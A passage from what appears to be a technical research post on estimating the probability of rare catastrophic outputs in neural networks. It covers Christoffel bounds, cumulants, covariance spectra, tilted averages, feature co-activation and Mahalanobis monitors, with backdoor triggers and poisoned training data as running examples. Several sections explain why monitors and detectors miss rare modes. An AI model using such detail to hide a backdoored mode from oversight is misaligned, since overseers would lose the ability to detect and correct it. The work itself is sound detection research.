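A mode of weight 10⁻⁶ located ten standard deviations from the mean is compatible with exactly Gaussian moments through order six. An estimator would need the first eight exact moments to exclude it, and the first ten to show that the probability of exceeding seven standard deviations is below one in a million.

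Li (2026), in *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning*, also uses the Christoffel function, to study adversaries who corrupt training data. The learning algorithm discards outliers using only low-order moments, and Li shows that the function's value at a point is exactly the amount of corruption an adversary can hide there. In Li's example, a corruption of 10⁻⁴ at a hundred standard deviations adds 1 to the variance, which is about all that a total variance of 1 allows. The same corruption adds 10,000 to the fourth moment, which is 3 for a Gaussian. Data analysts had already used the function to flag outliers, treating a large value as the mark of a typical point. In Li's setting, a large value means that an adversary can hide more corruption at that point.

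A limit on the tail can be sharp by the standards of ordinary statistics and still be far too loose for a catastrophe that must almost never happen. The conclusion above is therefore compatible with *Moments Determine the Tail of a Distribution (But Not Much Else)* (Lindsay and Basak, 2000), which bounds how much two distributions with the same moments can differ and finds that moments fix the tail much more sharply than the center. The table shows the same pattern. With eight Gaussian moments, the Christoffel function is 0.53 at the mean, which is close to useless, and 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ at ten standard deviations.

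Portnoy (2015), in *Maximizing Probability Bounds Under Moment-Matching Restrictions*, adds that no distribution attains Lindsay and Basak's bound on the maximal difference from a Gaussian when the number of matched even moments is odd. The limits in the table, however, are attainable. For six moments at x = 10, the distribution that attains the limit puts a probability of 6.2 × 10⁻⁶ at 10 and the rest on three points, at about −1.83, −0.10 and 1.62.

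A mode of weight 10⁻⁶ is well inside the six-moment limit, so the bulk can have a smooth density instead of the extreme case's three points, which no real activation has. The bulk only has to compensate for what the mode adds. The mode contributes about 1 to the sixth moment, so the bulk must contribute about 14 instead of the Gaussian 15. Cutting off a Gaussian's tails at around 3.6 standard deviations has roughly that effect, although the lower moments would then need small adjustments. A trained network has no particular reason to compensate exactly, but ruling that out requires knowing the bulk's tails, which the six numbers do not determine.

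The table shows how much of an estimate follows from the tracked numbers and how much is assumed. The Gaussian estimate of the probability of exceeding 7 was 1.3 × 10⁻¹², but six Gaussian moments guarantee only that it is at most 5.4 × 10⁻⁵. The estimate is about 40 million times smaller than this bound because it assumes that the higher cumulants are zero.

### Errors in the moments

The bound is the average of a polynomial whose highest power is X²ᵐ, so an error in the moment of order 2m changes the bound in proportion. At x = 10, if the eighth moment is underestimated by 25, or 24% of its Gaussian value of 105, the true limit is twice the calculated one. Far from the mean, the relative error that has this effect falls from about 40% at order six to 13% at order ten and 0.6% at order twenty.

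The error usually comes from the mode itself, so these tolerances are harder to meet than they may sound. Suppose we estimate the eighth moment from 10,000 sampled outputs. If the outputs were Gaussian, the standard error would be about 14, which seems small enough to exclude a mode of weight 10⁻⁶ at ten standard deviations. In the running example the true eighth moment is about 235, but 99% of such samples contain no output from the mode and give an estimate near 105 with a small standard error. The bound requires the moments of the whole distribution, and a sample that misses the mode estimates only the moments of the bulk.

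Truncation creates a similar problem in estimates computed from the weights. An estimator that tracks cumulants up to order 4 can still output an eighth moment by setting the fifth through eighth cumulants to zero. That moment can't exclude anything, because the zeros are defaults. Only moments that the estimator has derived from the network, with a bound on their error, can go into the formula.

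The Alignment Research Center suggests that a good estimator may have to work with moments that no distribution could have, as long as nobody has found the inconsistency. A simple example of an inconsistency is a fourth moment smaller than the square of the second. Cantelli's inequality and its extensions assume that some distribution has the given moments, so they guarantee nothing about such an estimator.

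### Several features at once

Bertsimas and Popescu find bounds of this type by maximizing the probability of an event over all distributions with the given moments. A second problem, the dual, minimizes the average of a polynomial that is at least 1 on the event and at least 0 elsewhere. Under mild conditions the two problems give the same answer. For a single variable and any number of moments, that answer can be computed efficiently by semidefinite programming, a standard form of convex optimization.

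When a set of features has known means and covariances, the probability that their values fall in a given convex region is at most 1/(1 + d²), where d is the distance from the mean to the region, in units that take the covariances into account. For the detector that fires when twenty features are all active, each of which is active with probability 1/100, d² = 1,980 if all the covariances are exactly zero, so the bound is about 5 × 10⁻⁴.

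Knowing that each feature is either on or off tightens the limit a little. The probability that all twenty are on cannot exceed the probability that any given pair is on, which is 10⁻⁴. A distribution reaches this limit if all twenty features are on together with probability 10⁻⁴, each is on alone with probability 0.0099, and all are off otherwise. This distribution has the same means and covariances as independent features, for which the probability of catastrophe would be 10⁻⁴⁰.

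Adding third-order statistics does not fix the estimate. Suppose all twenty features are on together with probability 10⁻⁶, each pair is on alone with probability 0.000099, and each single feature is on alone with probability 0.008118. Every single feature, pair and triple is then active exactly as often as under independence. An estimator with perfect joint cumulants through order three would put the probability that all twenty are on at 10⁻⁴⁰, but the true value is 10⁻⁶, the probability of the trigger. Exact fourth-order statistics would exclude this case, since each set of four is active together once in 10⁶ inputs, compared with once in 10⁸ under independence.

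This example is easy because it is symmetric. Bertsimas and Popescu prove that finding the best bound for many variables is NP-hard once the given moments include third or higher orders. The problem is then at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known efficient algorithm. An engineer can still pick a convenient polynomial and get a valid bound, but it may be much weaker than the best one.

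### A mode in an unknown direction

So far we have assumed that the estimator measures cumulants along the right direction. Suppose a mode lies ten standard deviations out along an unknown direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Along a typical random direction, its displacement is only about 10/64, or 0.16, standard deviations. A mode of weight 10⁻⁶ changes the fourth cumulant along its own direction by 0.01, but if that direction is spread evenly over the coordinates, the mode changes each entry of the fourth-order cumulant by only about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

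Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, prove that such a search can require a very large amount of computation. They start from a one-dimensional distribution A whose first m moments equal those of a Gaussian. They place A along a hidden direction v in n dimensions and use an independent standard Gaussian in every perpendicular direction. In every direction, all cumulants up to order m then exactly equal those of a Gaussian. The first informative order is m + 1, which has about nᵐ⁺¹ entries to examine.

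Their theorem covers statistical-query algorithms. Such an algorithm submits a bounded function and receives the function's average over the distribution, with an error of any kind up to a fixed tolerance, but never sees individual samples. Methods based on moments, tensors and principal components all fit this description. To learn the distribution when v is unknown, the algorithm needs at least nᵐ⁺¹ queries unless its tolerance is as small as roughly n^(−(m + 1)/4) · √χ². Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average squared relative difference between A's density and the Gaussian density.

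In one application of the lower bound, k narrow, almost non-overlapping Gaussians along v resemble a set of rare modes. Their mixture matches the first 2k − 1 moments of a standard Gaussian. With k = 10, it matches nineteen moments, and its outermost components lie almost five standard deviations from the mean with a weight of about 4 × 10⁻⁶ each. An exhaustive search could identify such a mixture from a number of samples proportional to k log n, so the lower bound concerns computing time and not the amount of data. The bound does not depend on an assumption such as P ≠ NP.

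The theorem is of little use for the running example. For a mode as wide as the bulk, the factor χ² is at least p² exp(Δ²) − 1, which is about 3 × 10³¹ when p = 10⁻⁶ and Δ = 10. With m = 6 and n = 4,096, and ignoring constants, the tolerance in the theorem is in the billions. The answer to a query always lies between −1 and 1, so the theorem does not apply to any useful query. At five standard deviations, the mode adds only about 0.07 to χ², and the lower bound can apply. The proof therefore shows that moderately displaced modes can be hard to find, but leaves open whether a distant mode in an unknown direction is equally hard.

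Algorithms outside the statistical-query class may also do better. *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021) describes a clustering problem on which lattice methods outperform sum-of-squares, a powerful family of algorithms based on low-order moments. More importantly here, an estimator that reads the weights has information that no query to the output distribution provides. If a neuron detects the trigger, its incoming weights may directly reveal the direction v.

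### A function with at most one bad input

Rare behavior can be hard to detect even with access to a model's weights. The Alignment Research Center describes a function on N possible inputs that is equally likely to be 0 everywhere or to equal 1 on exactly one input. Telling these two cases apart is computationally hard, even with the function's code. The center expects that suitable logical formulas have this property.

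The true probability of a 1 is either 0 or 1/N. Without a way to distinguish the cases, the sensible estimate is the average, 1/(2N), even though it is wrong for every function. The center introduced the example to criticize estimators that describe activations by a genuine probability distribution over possible inputs. Such an estimator can return a nonzero estimate only if it has put some probability on the bad input, and since it usually cannot detect whether there is one, it must return 0. This is why the center considers inconsistent sets of moments.

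More generally, accurately estimating the average of an arbitrary efficiently computable function is at least NP-hard. So no choice of tracked statistics can be both fast to compute and reliable for every network, unless every problem in NP can be solved efficiently. A method for estimating the probability of rare catastrophes from weights would probably be infeasible if it had to work in the worst case.

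### Matching the process that selected the model

The center replies that an estimate only has to be as well informed as the AI system or the process that produced that system, so the worst case is the wrong standard. It gives the example of a model that behaves catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a logical formula F. The formula is a list of clauses that must all hold, each of which names three variables and fails for one of their eight settings. If F was drawn at random and has C clauses, the average probability that a random input satisfies such a formula is (7/8)ᶜ. That is a reasonable estimate for F even though computing the true value may be infeasible.

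Suppose somebody chose F with a particular solution in mind. With 100 variables and 600 clauses, the estimate for a random formula is 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵, but a single solution makes the probability at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or 7.9 × 10⁻³¹, which is about 50,000 times larger. Nobody can easily find the solution by inspecting the clauses, but the person who wrote them knew it, and an estimator with the same knowledge would have avoided the error.

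Training plays that person's role. The center says that treating a trained network as a random one would give a terrible estimate, because training selected it. But the center argues that training, being an efficient process itself, proves that the relevant information can be available to an efficient process. The center hopes to start from an estimate for a random network and update it alongside training, using whatever information training used.

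This is a good answer to the demand for worst-case accuracy, and it explains why the function with one bad input need not be alarming. If the function was not selected for having a bad input, 1/(2N) is a fair estimate, and it is negligible for large N. However, this solution is still a hope, and several of its assumptions could be false.

The first is that the information that influenced training is available in a form an estimator can use. Gradient descent keeps changes that reduce the loss but does not record why they reduce it. The person who planted a solution in F could write it down, but a training run may contain the cause of a rare mode only as the combined effect of millions of small updates. Extracting that cause could take far more compute than the training did.

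The reply also assumes that dangerous modes arise from selection. The center claims that if a model sometimes deliberately decides to act catastrophically, some available information would reveal this. That seems plausible for a deceptive model, but less clear for a mode that arises as a side effect of something useful, where no step of training favored the catastrophic behavior itself.

Finally, the developers must have access to the whole process that selected the model. If an attacker slipped poisoned examples into the training data, that process includes the attacker's choice of trigger. The poisoned examples may reveal the choice if the developers kept them. A developer who downloads the finished weights has neither the examples nor the history of the run, and would have to judge the model with less information than went into making it.

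## Choosing statistics that respond to a rare mode

Some statistics respond to a rare mode much more strongly than a mean or a variance does. We compare six kinds on the running example, a bulk N(0, 1) with a mode N(10, 1) of weight 10⁻⁶. An engineer choosing between them needs to know how much the mode changes each statistic, at which p and Δ the change becomes noticeable, and what they must already know about the model to compute the statistic.

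### Higher cumulants along a chosen direction

When each activation vector X is projected onto a unit vector v, the k-th cumulant of the projection v·X is a single number. A mode with probability p at distance Δ along v changes that number by about pΔᵏ. If τ is our uncertainty about the cumulant's normal value, the mode becomes noticeable when Δ exceeds (τ/p)^(1/k). With p = 10⁻⁶ and τ = 0.1, that distance is 316 standard deviations for the variance, 18 for the fourth cumulant and 7 for the sixth.

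In practice τ rises with the order, especially when the cumulants are estimated from samples. *Efficient computation of higher order cumulant tensors* (Domino, Gawron and Pawela, 2017) bounds the error of a k-th central moment estimated from t samples by √(M₂ₖ/t), where M₂ₖ is the central moment of order 2k. In the running example, M₈ is about 235 and M₁₂ about 1.8 million. The mode changes the fourth moment by 0.01 and the sixth by 1, so the bound falls to the size of the effect after 2.4 million samples for the fourth moment and 1.8 million for the sixth. That many samples already include about two outputs from the mode, so estimating high cumulants from them has almost no advantage over looking at the outputs. High orders help only if the estimator can obtain them without sampling.

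The analyst also has to choose v. One way is to search for a direction with a large excess kurtosis, which is the fourth cumulant divided by the square of the variance. *The kurtosis of normal variance-mean mixtures* (2026) notes that such directions may indicate clusters, outliers or tail events that an analysis of covariances misses. Peña and Prieto (2007), in *Combining Random and Specific Directions for Outlier Detection and Robust Estimation*, build on their 2001 method, which looks for outliers along the directions of greatest and least kurtosis. If the bulk and a small group of outliers are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix, the direction of greatest kurtosis is Fisher's linear discriminant, the direction in which Δ is largest.

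A large group of outliers lowers the kurtosis instead, because it gives the distribution two humps. In Peña and Prieto's examples, the ordinary kurtosis (3 for a Gaussian) is 7.85 with 10% outliers and 1.78 with 30%. They put the change from raising to lowering the kurtosis at 28.9% outliers. However, the fourth cumulant of a Bernoulli variable changes sign at 21.1%, and *The use of a common location measure in the invariant coordinate selection* (2015) derives the same figure. A rare mode accounts for a much smaller share of outputs than either threshold, so the search should maximize kurtosis.

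*Kurtosis-based projection pursuit for matrix-valued data* (2021) reports that one kurtosis-based method mostly found directions dominated by outliers. We want such directions when looking for a rare mode, though they are a nuisance to a statistician looking for large clusters. But every sampled output is an outlier along its own direction. In 4,096 dimensions, an ordinary output lies about 64 standard deviations from the center. If we project N outputs onto the direction of one of them, that output alone contributes 64⁴/N to the fourth moment, which falls to 0.01, the size of the mode's effect, only when N reaches 1.7 billion. Searching for the mode's direction with samples would take over a thousand times as many outputs as waiting for the mode to appear.

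The alternative is to store the cumulants for all directions at once. A full tensor of order k has nᵏ entries, but the order of the indices does not matter, and Domino and colleagues use this symmetry to reduce storage and computation roughly k!-fold. At width 256, that leaves 183 million distinct entries at the fourth order and 4.1 × 10¹¹ at the sixth, or about 1.7 terabytes at four bytes each. For their random networks, Wu and colleagues found a factorized form whose size is of order nᵏ⁻¹. This is a large saving at the third order, but at the sixth it requires about 10¹² numbers, more than the symmetric tensor.

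A less demanding option is to keep only a summary of the tensor. When the maximum order is 3, Wu and colleagues also track the full trace of the fourth-order tensor, the sum of κ(X_i, X_i, X_j, X_j) over all i and j. In an isotropic bulk, meaning one with variance 1 in every direction, a mode adds pΔ⁴ to this trace whatever its direction, so no search is necessary. But the trace also includes the ordinary non-Gaussian structure of every neuron. For 256 independent ReLU outputs with Gaussian inputs, rescaled to variance 1, it is already about 616, and the mode in the running example would add 0.01.

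### The covariance spectrum

The eigenvectors of a covariance matrix are perpendicular, uncorrelated directions, and its eigenvalues are the variances along them. The largest eigenvalue is the greatest variance in any direction. If the bulk is isotropic and the rare mode has the same shape, the mode adds p(1 − p)Δ² to one eigenvalue and leaves the rest unchanged. In the running example, that eigenvalue rises from 1 to 1.0001. It responds no more strongly than the variance along a known direction, but its eigenvector gives the direction when it isn't known in advance.

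If a fraction ε of the outputs moves the overall mean by δ along some direction, it adds about δ²/ε to the variance along that direction. This is the central lemma of robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay accurate when some of the data is corrupted.

To prove it, let m₀ and σ₀² be the mean and variance of the other outputs along the direction, and m₁ and σ₁² those of the fraction. The overall mean is (1 − ε)m₀ + εm₁, which differs from m₀ by ε(m₁ − m₀). So δ = ε|m₁ − m₀|, and the fraction lies at an average distance of δ/ε from the rest. The total variance is the average variance within the two groups plus the variance between their means:

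variance = (1 − ε)σ₀² + εσ₁² + ε(1 − ε)(m₁ − m₀)²

Substituting δ/ε for the distance turns the last term into (1 − ε)δ²/ε. Since σ₁² cannot be negative, the total exceeds σ₀² by at least (1 − ε)δ²/ε − εσ₀². If ε is small and δ is much larger than εσ₀, this lower bound is approximately δ²/ε. In the running example, δ = 10⁻⁵ and ε = 10⁻⁶, so the bound is about 10⁻⁴, as before.

The lemma also implies that if no eigenvalue is unusually large, a small fraction of outliers cannot have moved the mean very far. But the textbook chapter *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation* explains that an algorithm for estimating a mean only has to detect "consequential outliers", the ones that significantly affect the estimate. A catastrophic mode can be inconsequential in this sense. The University of Washington lecture notes *Spectral signatures and efficient certifiability* (2025) prove a bound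 on how far outliers can have moved the mean. The bound is 0.0024 when the fraction of outliers is 10⁻⁶, the largest eigenvalue is 1, and the variance of the good data is at most 1. The mode in the running example moves the mean by less than 1/200 of that.

The spectrum is most useful when the outliers look normal individually but share a direction. *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (Dong, Hopkins and Li, 2019) describes such data. In 4,096 dimensions, a group of outputs displaced by 64 standard deviations in one direction does not have to be any farther from the center than ordinary outputs. If the group makes up 1% of the data, it adds about 41 to an eigenvalue that would otherwise be 1. Researchers who use this method to look for poisoned training examples work with shares of roughly 1%. If the same group makes up 10⁻⁶ of the data,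 it adds 0.004.

Sampling noise makes such a small change very hard to detect. Even when every true eigenvalue is 1, the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix estimated from N outputs in n dimensions range over about 1 ± 2√(n/N). For n = 4,096, reducing 2√(n/N) to 10⁻⁴ takes about 1.6 trillion outputs.

The bulk of a real network's activations isn't isotropic, so the top eigenvector usually describes ordinary variation. The standard remedy is whitening, a linear transformation that makes the covariance matrix the identity. But whitening the activations with their own covariance matrix makes every eigenvalue exactly 1, so the mode disappears from the spectrum. The reference covariance has to come from other data, such as inputs known not to trigger the mode. Finding a mode in an unknown direction therefore still requires an accurate description of the bulk in every direction.

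### Tilted averages

A tilted average is the average of exp(λX), where λ is a number that we choose. It gives large values of X exponentially more weight as λ grows. Because X = Z + ΔB in the running example and the two parts are independent, the logarithm of the tilted average is a sum:

ln E[exp(λX)] = λ²/2 + ln(1 − p + p·exp(λΔ))

The first term comes from the bulk and the second from the mode. Most of the average comes from the mode once p·exp(λΔ) exceeds 1, which happens when λ is greater than about ln(1/p)/Δ, or 1.38 here.

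| λ | Contribution of the bulk | Contribution of the mode | Share of the average due to the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.00015 | 0.015% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.022 | 2.2% |
| 1.38 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 1.125 | 1.45 | 77% |
| 2 | 2 | 6.2 | 99.8% |
| 3 | 4.5 | 16.2 | over 99.99% |

The threshold grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. At the same distance, the threshold for a mode of weight 10⁻¹² is λ = 2.8, twice that for a mode of weight 10⁻⁶.

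A tilted average can also rule out modes by bounding their probability. Since exp(λX) is at least exp(λx) whenever X ≥ x, the probability of reaching x is at most E[exp(λX)]/exp(λx). If the tilted average at λ = 2 has its Gaussian value of e², the probability of reaching ten standard deviations is at most e⁻¹⁸, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. Getting an equally strong bound from moments requires the first ten.

The logarithm of the tilted average is the function whose power series defines the cumulants, but adding up only the low-order cumulants an estimator already tracks can miss most of a rare mode's contribution. Cesarone, Giacometti and Ricci (2023), in *Non-parametric cumulants approach for outlier detection of multivariate financial data*, point out that for small λ the variance essentially determines the function (if the mean is zero), while for large λ the higher cumulants dominate. In the running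 example, the mode contributes about p(λΔ)ᵏ/k! to the k-th term. At λ = 2 these contributions grow until k is about 20, so stopping the series at the fourth order gives a total contribution of 0.008 instead of the true 6.2.

Adding more terms doesn't solve the problem. The sum reaches 0.12 at order six, 5.2 at order ten, 19 at order twelve and 228 at order twenty. The series diverges because the logarithm has a singularity wherever 1 − p + p·exp(λΔ) is zero. The nearest singularities are at complex values of λ with absolute value 1.42, and a power series converges only up to its nearest singularity. The series therefore stops converging almost exactly where the mode begins to dominate. An estimator has to calculate the tilted average directly at the chosen λ, rather than from the cumulants.

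Ordinary sampling won't do this either, since 10,000 outputs will probably include none from the mode and give a logarithm near 2. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) use the reweighted distribution, whose normalizing constant is a tilted average. They note that the constant often can't be calculated exactly, and estimate it from samples drawn at several values of λ.

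The method also depends on the tails of the bulk. If the bulk were exponential with variance 1, the tilted average would be infinite for every λ ≥ 1, so we could never raise λ to the 1.38 that the mode requires. Bounded activations keep the average finite, but a heavy tail may still contribute far more to it than the mode does.

In several dimensions, λ is a vector. At length 2, the mode supplies at least half of the average only if λ points within about 46 degrees of the mode. Cesarone and colleagues look for outliers by fixing the length and finding the direction that maximizes the function, and they warn that such problems normally have many local maxima. A typical random direction in 4,096 dimensions is almost perpendicular to the mode, and there the mode contributes only 4 × 10⁻⁷, so a search that starts there has almost nothing to guide it. The angle can be larger for longer vectors,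 up to 82 degrees at length 10, but the bulk then contributes 50, and a 2% error in that figure would hide a mode near that limit.

### Conditional cumulants

Suppose a feature of the model is active with probability q, and is always active when the model is in the rare mode. Among the outputs for which the feature is active, the mode has weight p/q instead of p. With q = 10⁻⁴, p/q is 1 in 100. If the bulk keeps its mean and variance under this condition, the conditional variance is 1 + 0.01 × 0.99 × 100 = 1.99, about double the unconditional variance. The fourth cumulant rises from 0.01 to about 93.

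In general, the conditional variance doubles when q is about pΔ². The feature needs to be at least this rare to raise the variance enough to be useful. A rarer feature raises it more and may also make the Gaussian estimate of the catastrophe probability usable. The table gives that estimate for the event X > 7, summing the contributions from outputs with and without the feature. The true probability is 10⁻⁶.

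| Probability of the feature, q | Mode's weight given the feature | Conditional variance | Estimate of P(X > 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no condition) | 10⁻⁶ | 1.0001 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² |
| 10⁻³ | 0.001 | 1.10 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.01 | 1.99 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 | 10 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.5 | 26 | 7 × 10⁻⁷ |

A feature with q = 10⁻⁴ makes the mode obvious, but the estimate is 20,000 times too small. At q = 10⁻⁵, the estimate is within a factor of four. Sampling also improves if someone can generate inputs that activate the feature. At q = 10⁻⁴, a thousand such inputs produce ten outputs from the mode on average, so counting is enough.

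The feature has to contain all or much of the mode. If the feature is active for only a share c of the mode, the mode's weight conditional on the feature is cp/q. If the feature is independent of the mode, then c = q and the weight stays at p, however rare the feature is. A backdoor with the trigger "the date is in 2032 and the user asks about dams" would show up if we conditioned on questions about dams, but not if we conditioned on questions in French.

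Estimators can already use such conditions when someone supplies them. *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions* (2022) trained small networks on the cumulants of each input class separately, using the training labels to split the data. For the handwritten digits in MNIST, classification depended largely on means and covariances. But the paper also constructs a data set whose classes differ only in correlations of third and higher order. If a mode differed from the bulk only in that way, the conditional means and variances would not reveal it, even under the right condition.

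Conditioning can help even when the condition doesn't isolate the rare event exactly. For its logical formulas, the Alignment Research Center describes a method that conditions on the number of true variables, treats the clauses as independent for each number, and averages the results. Suppose there are 100 variables and 100 clauses, each of which requires at least one of three different variables to be true. If the clauses are treated as independent without conditioning, the estimated probability that a random assignment satisfies all of them is (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. Conditioning on the count gives 2.0 × 10⁻⁴, about 130 times as much. Most of this larger estimate comes from assignments with roughly 55 to 68 true variables, which are much more likely to satisfy every clause. The count matters because it affects all the clauses together, even though no two clauses are strongly correlated.

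### Joint activation of features

When features are either on or off, we can track the probability that several are on together. In the example with twenty features, each is on with probability 1/100, and a trigger of probability 10⁻⁶ switches on all of them. The probability that any given k features are all on together is about 100⁻ᵏ + 10⁻⁶. The trigger raises this probability by 1% for a pair, doubles it from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ for three features, and multiplies it by about 100 for four.

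The response becomes large when p exceeds the product of the features' separate probabilities, or equivalently when k exceeds ln(1/p)/ln(1/q), where q is now the probability of a single feature. The third joint cumulant of three features, divided by their standard deviations, is only about 0.001, and an estimator with a threshold set for standardized cumulants of the usual size would discard it. Relative to the probability that independence predicts, the same shift is an increase of 100%. This comparison is valid only if the features are close to independent in the bulk. Ordinary features often occur together for harmless reasons, and if one prompt in 100,000 activated all three for such reasons, those prompts would hide the trigger.

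An engineer can check every triple of twenty features, since there are only 1,140, but a layer with 16,384 features has about 7 × 10¹¹ triples. For a layer that size, the engineer first needs some idea of which features contribute to a catastrophe, and could perhaps get it by working backwards from the detector.

Features are usually found with sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of directions, only a few of which are active on any one input. The Alignment Research Center observes that if catastrophic inputs are rare, the autoencoder's training data probably contains none, so the autoencoder may never learn the relevant features. The center therefore proposes learning them from a calculated distribution of activations. In its proposal, each feature has its own distribution of strengths, and all the strengths are independent.

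With the twenty features alone, such a model would still estimate the probability of catastrophe as 10⁻⁴⁰, because it cannot represent the trigger's effect as a dependence. It would need a twenty-first feature for the trigger, one that points in all twenty directions and is active with probability 10⁻⁶. Leaving this feature out makes the estimate too low by a factor of 10³⁴, but adds only about 10⁻⁶ × ln(10³⁴), or 8 × 10⁻⁵ nats, to the KL divergence that the center's training objective is meant to reduce. The center considers finding an objective more sensitive to such errors a major open question for this approach.

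### Distance scores for single outputs

The remaining approach scores each output separately. The most common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation vector x lies from the bulk's mean μ in units that take the bulk's covariance matrix Σ into account:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

In one dimension, this score is the number of standard deviations from the mean. Outputs from the mode score around 10, while about one in 500 million ordinary outputs scores above 6. A monitor with a threshold of 6 would flag nearly every output from the mode.

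The score becomes much less useful when there are many dimensions and the mode is displaced along only one. For a Gaussian bulk in n dimensions, d² has mean n and standard deviation √(2n), which is about 90 for n = 4,096. The mode adds only Δ² = 100 to the mean. Its outputs score about 64.8 on average and ordinary outputs about 64, so the two sets of scores overlap heavily. If the monitor may flag only one ordinary output in a million, the mode has to lie about 21 standard deviations away before the monitor catches half of its outputs. Lecture notes from the University of Washington make the same point about outliers in general: any distance threshold has to grow like √n, and outliers can fall below it.

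A projection onto the right direction does not have this problem. Dong and colleagues therefore designed a score between the two extremes. Their score for an output x is (x − μ)ᵀU(x − μ), where the weight matrix U is proportional to the matrix exponential of αΣ̄ and Σ̄ is the covariance matrix of all the data. When α is 0, the score is the squared ordinary distance divided by n. As α grows, directions with unusually large variance count for more, until only the top eigenvector matters. An intermediate α worked best in their experiments, but the outliers there were far more common than one in a million. If the running example's mode is hidden in 4,096 dimensions, the eigenvalue is 1.0001 in the mode's direction and 1 in every other, so α has to reach about 83,000 before the mode's direction gets half the weight. At that α, the score would amplify any error in the covariance matrix just as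 strongly.

Outliers can also distort μ and Σ. A group that makes up a tenth of the data can never have an average Mahalanobis distance above 3 along its own direction, because moving it farther away also increases the variance. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) reviews an estimator of the mean and covariance that resists such groups. This precaution matters little for very rare modes. In the running example, including the mode in the covariance lowers its own score from 10 to 9.9995, and the limit at a weight of 10⁻⁶ is about 1,000.

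A high score flags a case when it occurs but does not give the probability of the next one. The average score doesn't either, because the average of d² is exactly n for every distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, with or without a rare mode. The share of outputs above a threshold does depend on the mode, but estimating that share again means estimating a small probability. If none of 10,000 outputs is flagged, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. The score is therefore better suited to monitoring a deployed model than to deciding whether to deploy it. An unusual activation may still be harmless, so somebody has to examine the flagged outputs.

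### What each statistic requires

| Statistic | Effect of the mode | Noticeable when | Running example | Knowledge required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulant of order k along a direction | adds pΔᵏ | pΔᵏ exceeds the uncertainty in its normal value | fourth: 0 to 0.01; sixth: 0 to 1 | the direction and the bulk's own cumulant |
| Largest eigenvalue of the covariance | adds pΔ² | pΔ² exceeds the uncertainty in the bulk's covariance | 1 to 1.0001 | the bulk's covariance in every direction |
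| Logarithm of the tilted average | adds ln(1 − p + p·exp(λΔ)) | λ exceeds ln(1/p)/Δ | 2 to 8.2 at λ = 2 | the approximate direction and the bulk's tail |
| Conditional variance | adds about (p/q)Δ² | q is below about pΔ² | 1 to 1.99 at q = 10⁻⁴ | a feature that contains the mode |
| Joint activation of k features | adds about p | p exceeds the product of their probabilities | 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ for three of the twenty features | which features the mode activates, and how often they coincide in the bulk |
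| Mahalanobis distance of one output | adds Δ² to d² | Δ² is about five times √(2n) or more | about 1 to 10 in one dimension; 64 to 64.8 in 4,096 | the bulk's mean and covariance, and an output from the mode |

The statistics in the table that respond strongly all require knowing a direction, a feature or an event that contains the mode. The covariance spectrum requires the least such knowledge, and in the running example it changes by one part in 10,000. This suggests working out what is already known about the suspected failure before deciding how many orders of cumulants to track. If a detector's weights indicate a direction, a tilted average along it is probably more useful than another full tensor.

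So far, this pattern has appeared only in calculations on a few constructed mixtures. It could fail in trained networks if the bulk of their output distribution has tails heavy enough to dominate a tilted average, or if their ordinary features activate together too often for joint activations to stand out. It could also matter less than it seems to if the right direction is easy to find from the weights. Researchers could test it on models where they know the probability of the rare behavior or have planted the mode themselves.

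## Computing the statistics from a network's weights

Sampling cannot provide the more sensitive statistics. If a mode has weight 10⁻⁶, a sample of 100,000 outputs contains none from the mode about 90% of the time. The sixth cumulant, tilted average and covariance spectrum of such a sample look just like those of a sample from a model without the mode.

A better statistic doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a test wrongly flags 5% of samples from models without the mode. Even if it flags every sample that includes an output from the mode, it will flag only about 14% of samples from a model that has the mode. When a sample includes a single output from the mode, that output adds 10 to the sample's sixth moment, which is ten times the true shift.

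Sampling the cumulants of an early layer and calculating the later ones from the weights doesn't reveal a mode that is missing from the sample. The sampled cumulants lack the mode's contribution, and exact arithmetic in later layers can't restore it. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives a rule that excludes such mixtures of sampling and calculation: never assume that unseen behavior resembles seen behavior. The rule applies to the correlation between two neurons as well as to the model's outputs. *Competing with sampling* shows how strict the rule is. If a circuit with n input bits returns 1 on all of the hundred inputs tested, and its average output was previously estimated at 0, ARC would raise the estimate only to 100/2ⁿ unless there is a structural reason to expect the same result on other inputs.

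Winer allows the input distribution to be estimated from data, since nobody can deduce from a model's weights how often people ask for homework help. He considers this safe because nothing has optimized nature to fool the model's developers, whereas training may have optimized the model to do so. But a backdoor trigger that appears in one input per billion will usually be missing from the data, so its estimated probability depends on the family of distributions that the researchers chose to fit.

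### Cumulant propagation in random networks

Wu and colleagues ran the most thorough test of calculating cumulants from weights. Their estimator takes the weights of one network and averages over random inputs. Much of the theory of wide networks instead fixes the input and averages over random weights, so it can't show whether a particular model has a backdoor.

They draw each weight independently from a Gaussian with variance 2/n, where n is the width. They prove that the mean squared error is of order 1/nᴷ for a fixed number of layers. The basic algorithm takes time proportional to nᴷ⁺¹, and a factorized version is faster by a factor of n from the third order onward. To reach a small mean squared error ε², the factorized version needs time of order n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling.

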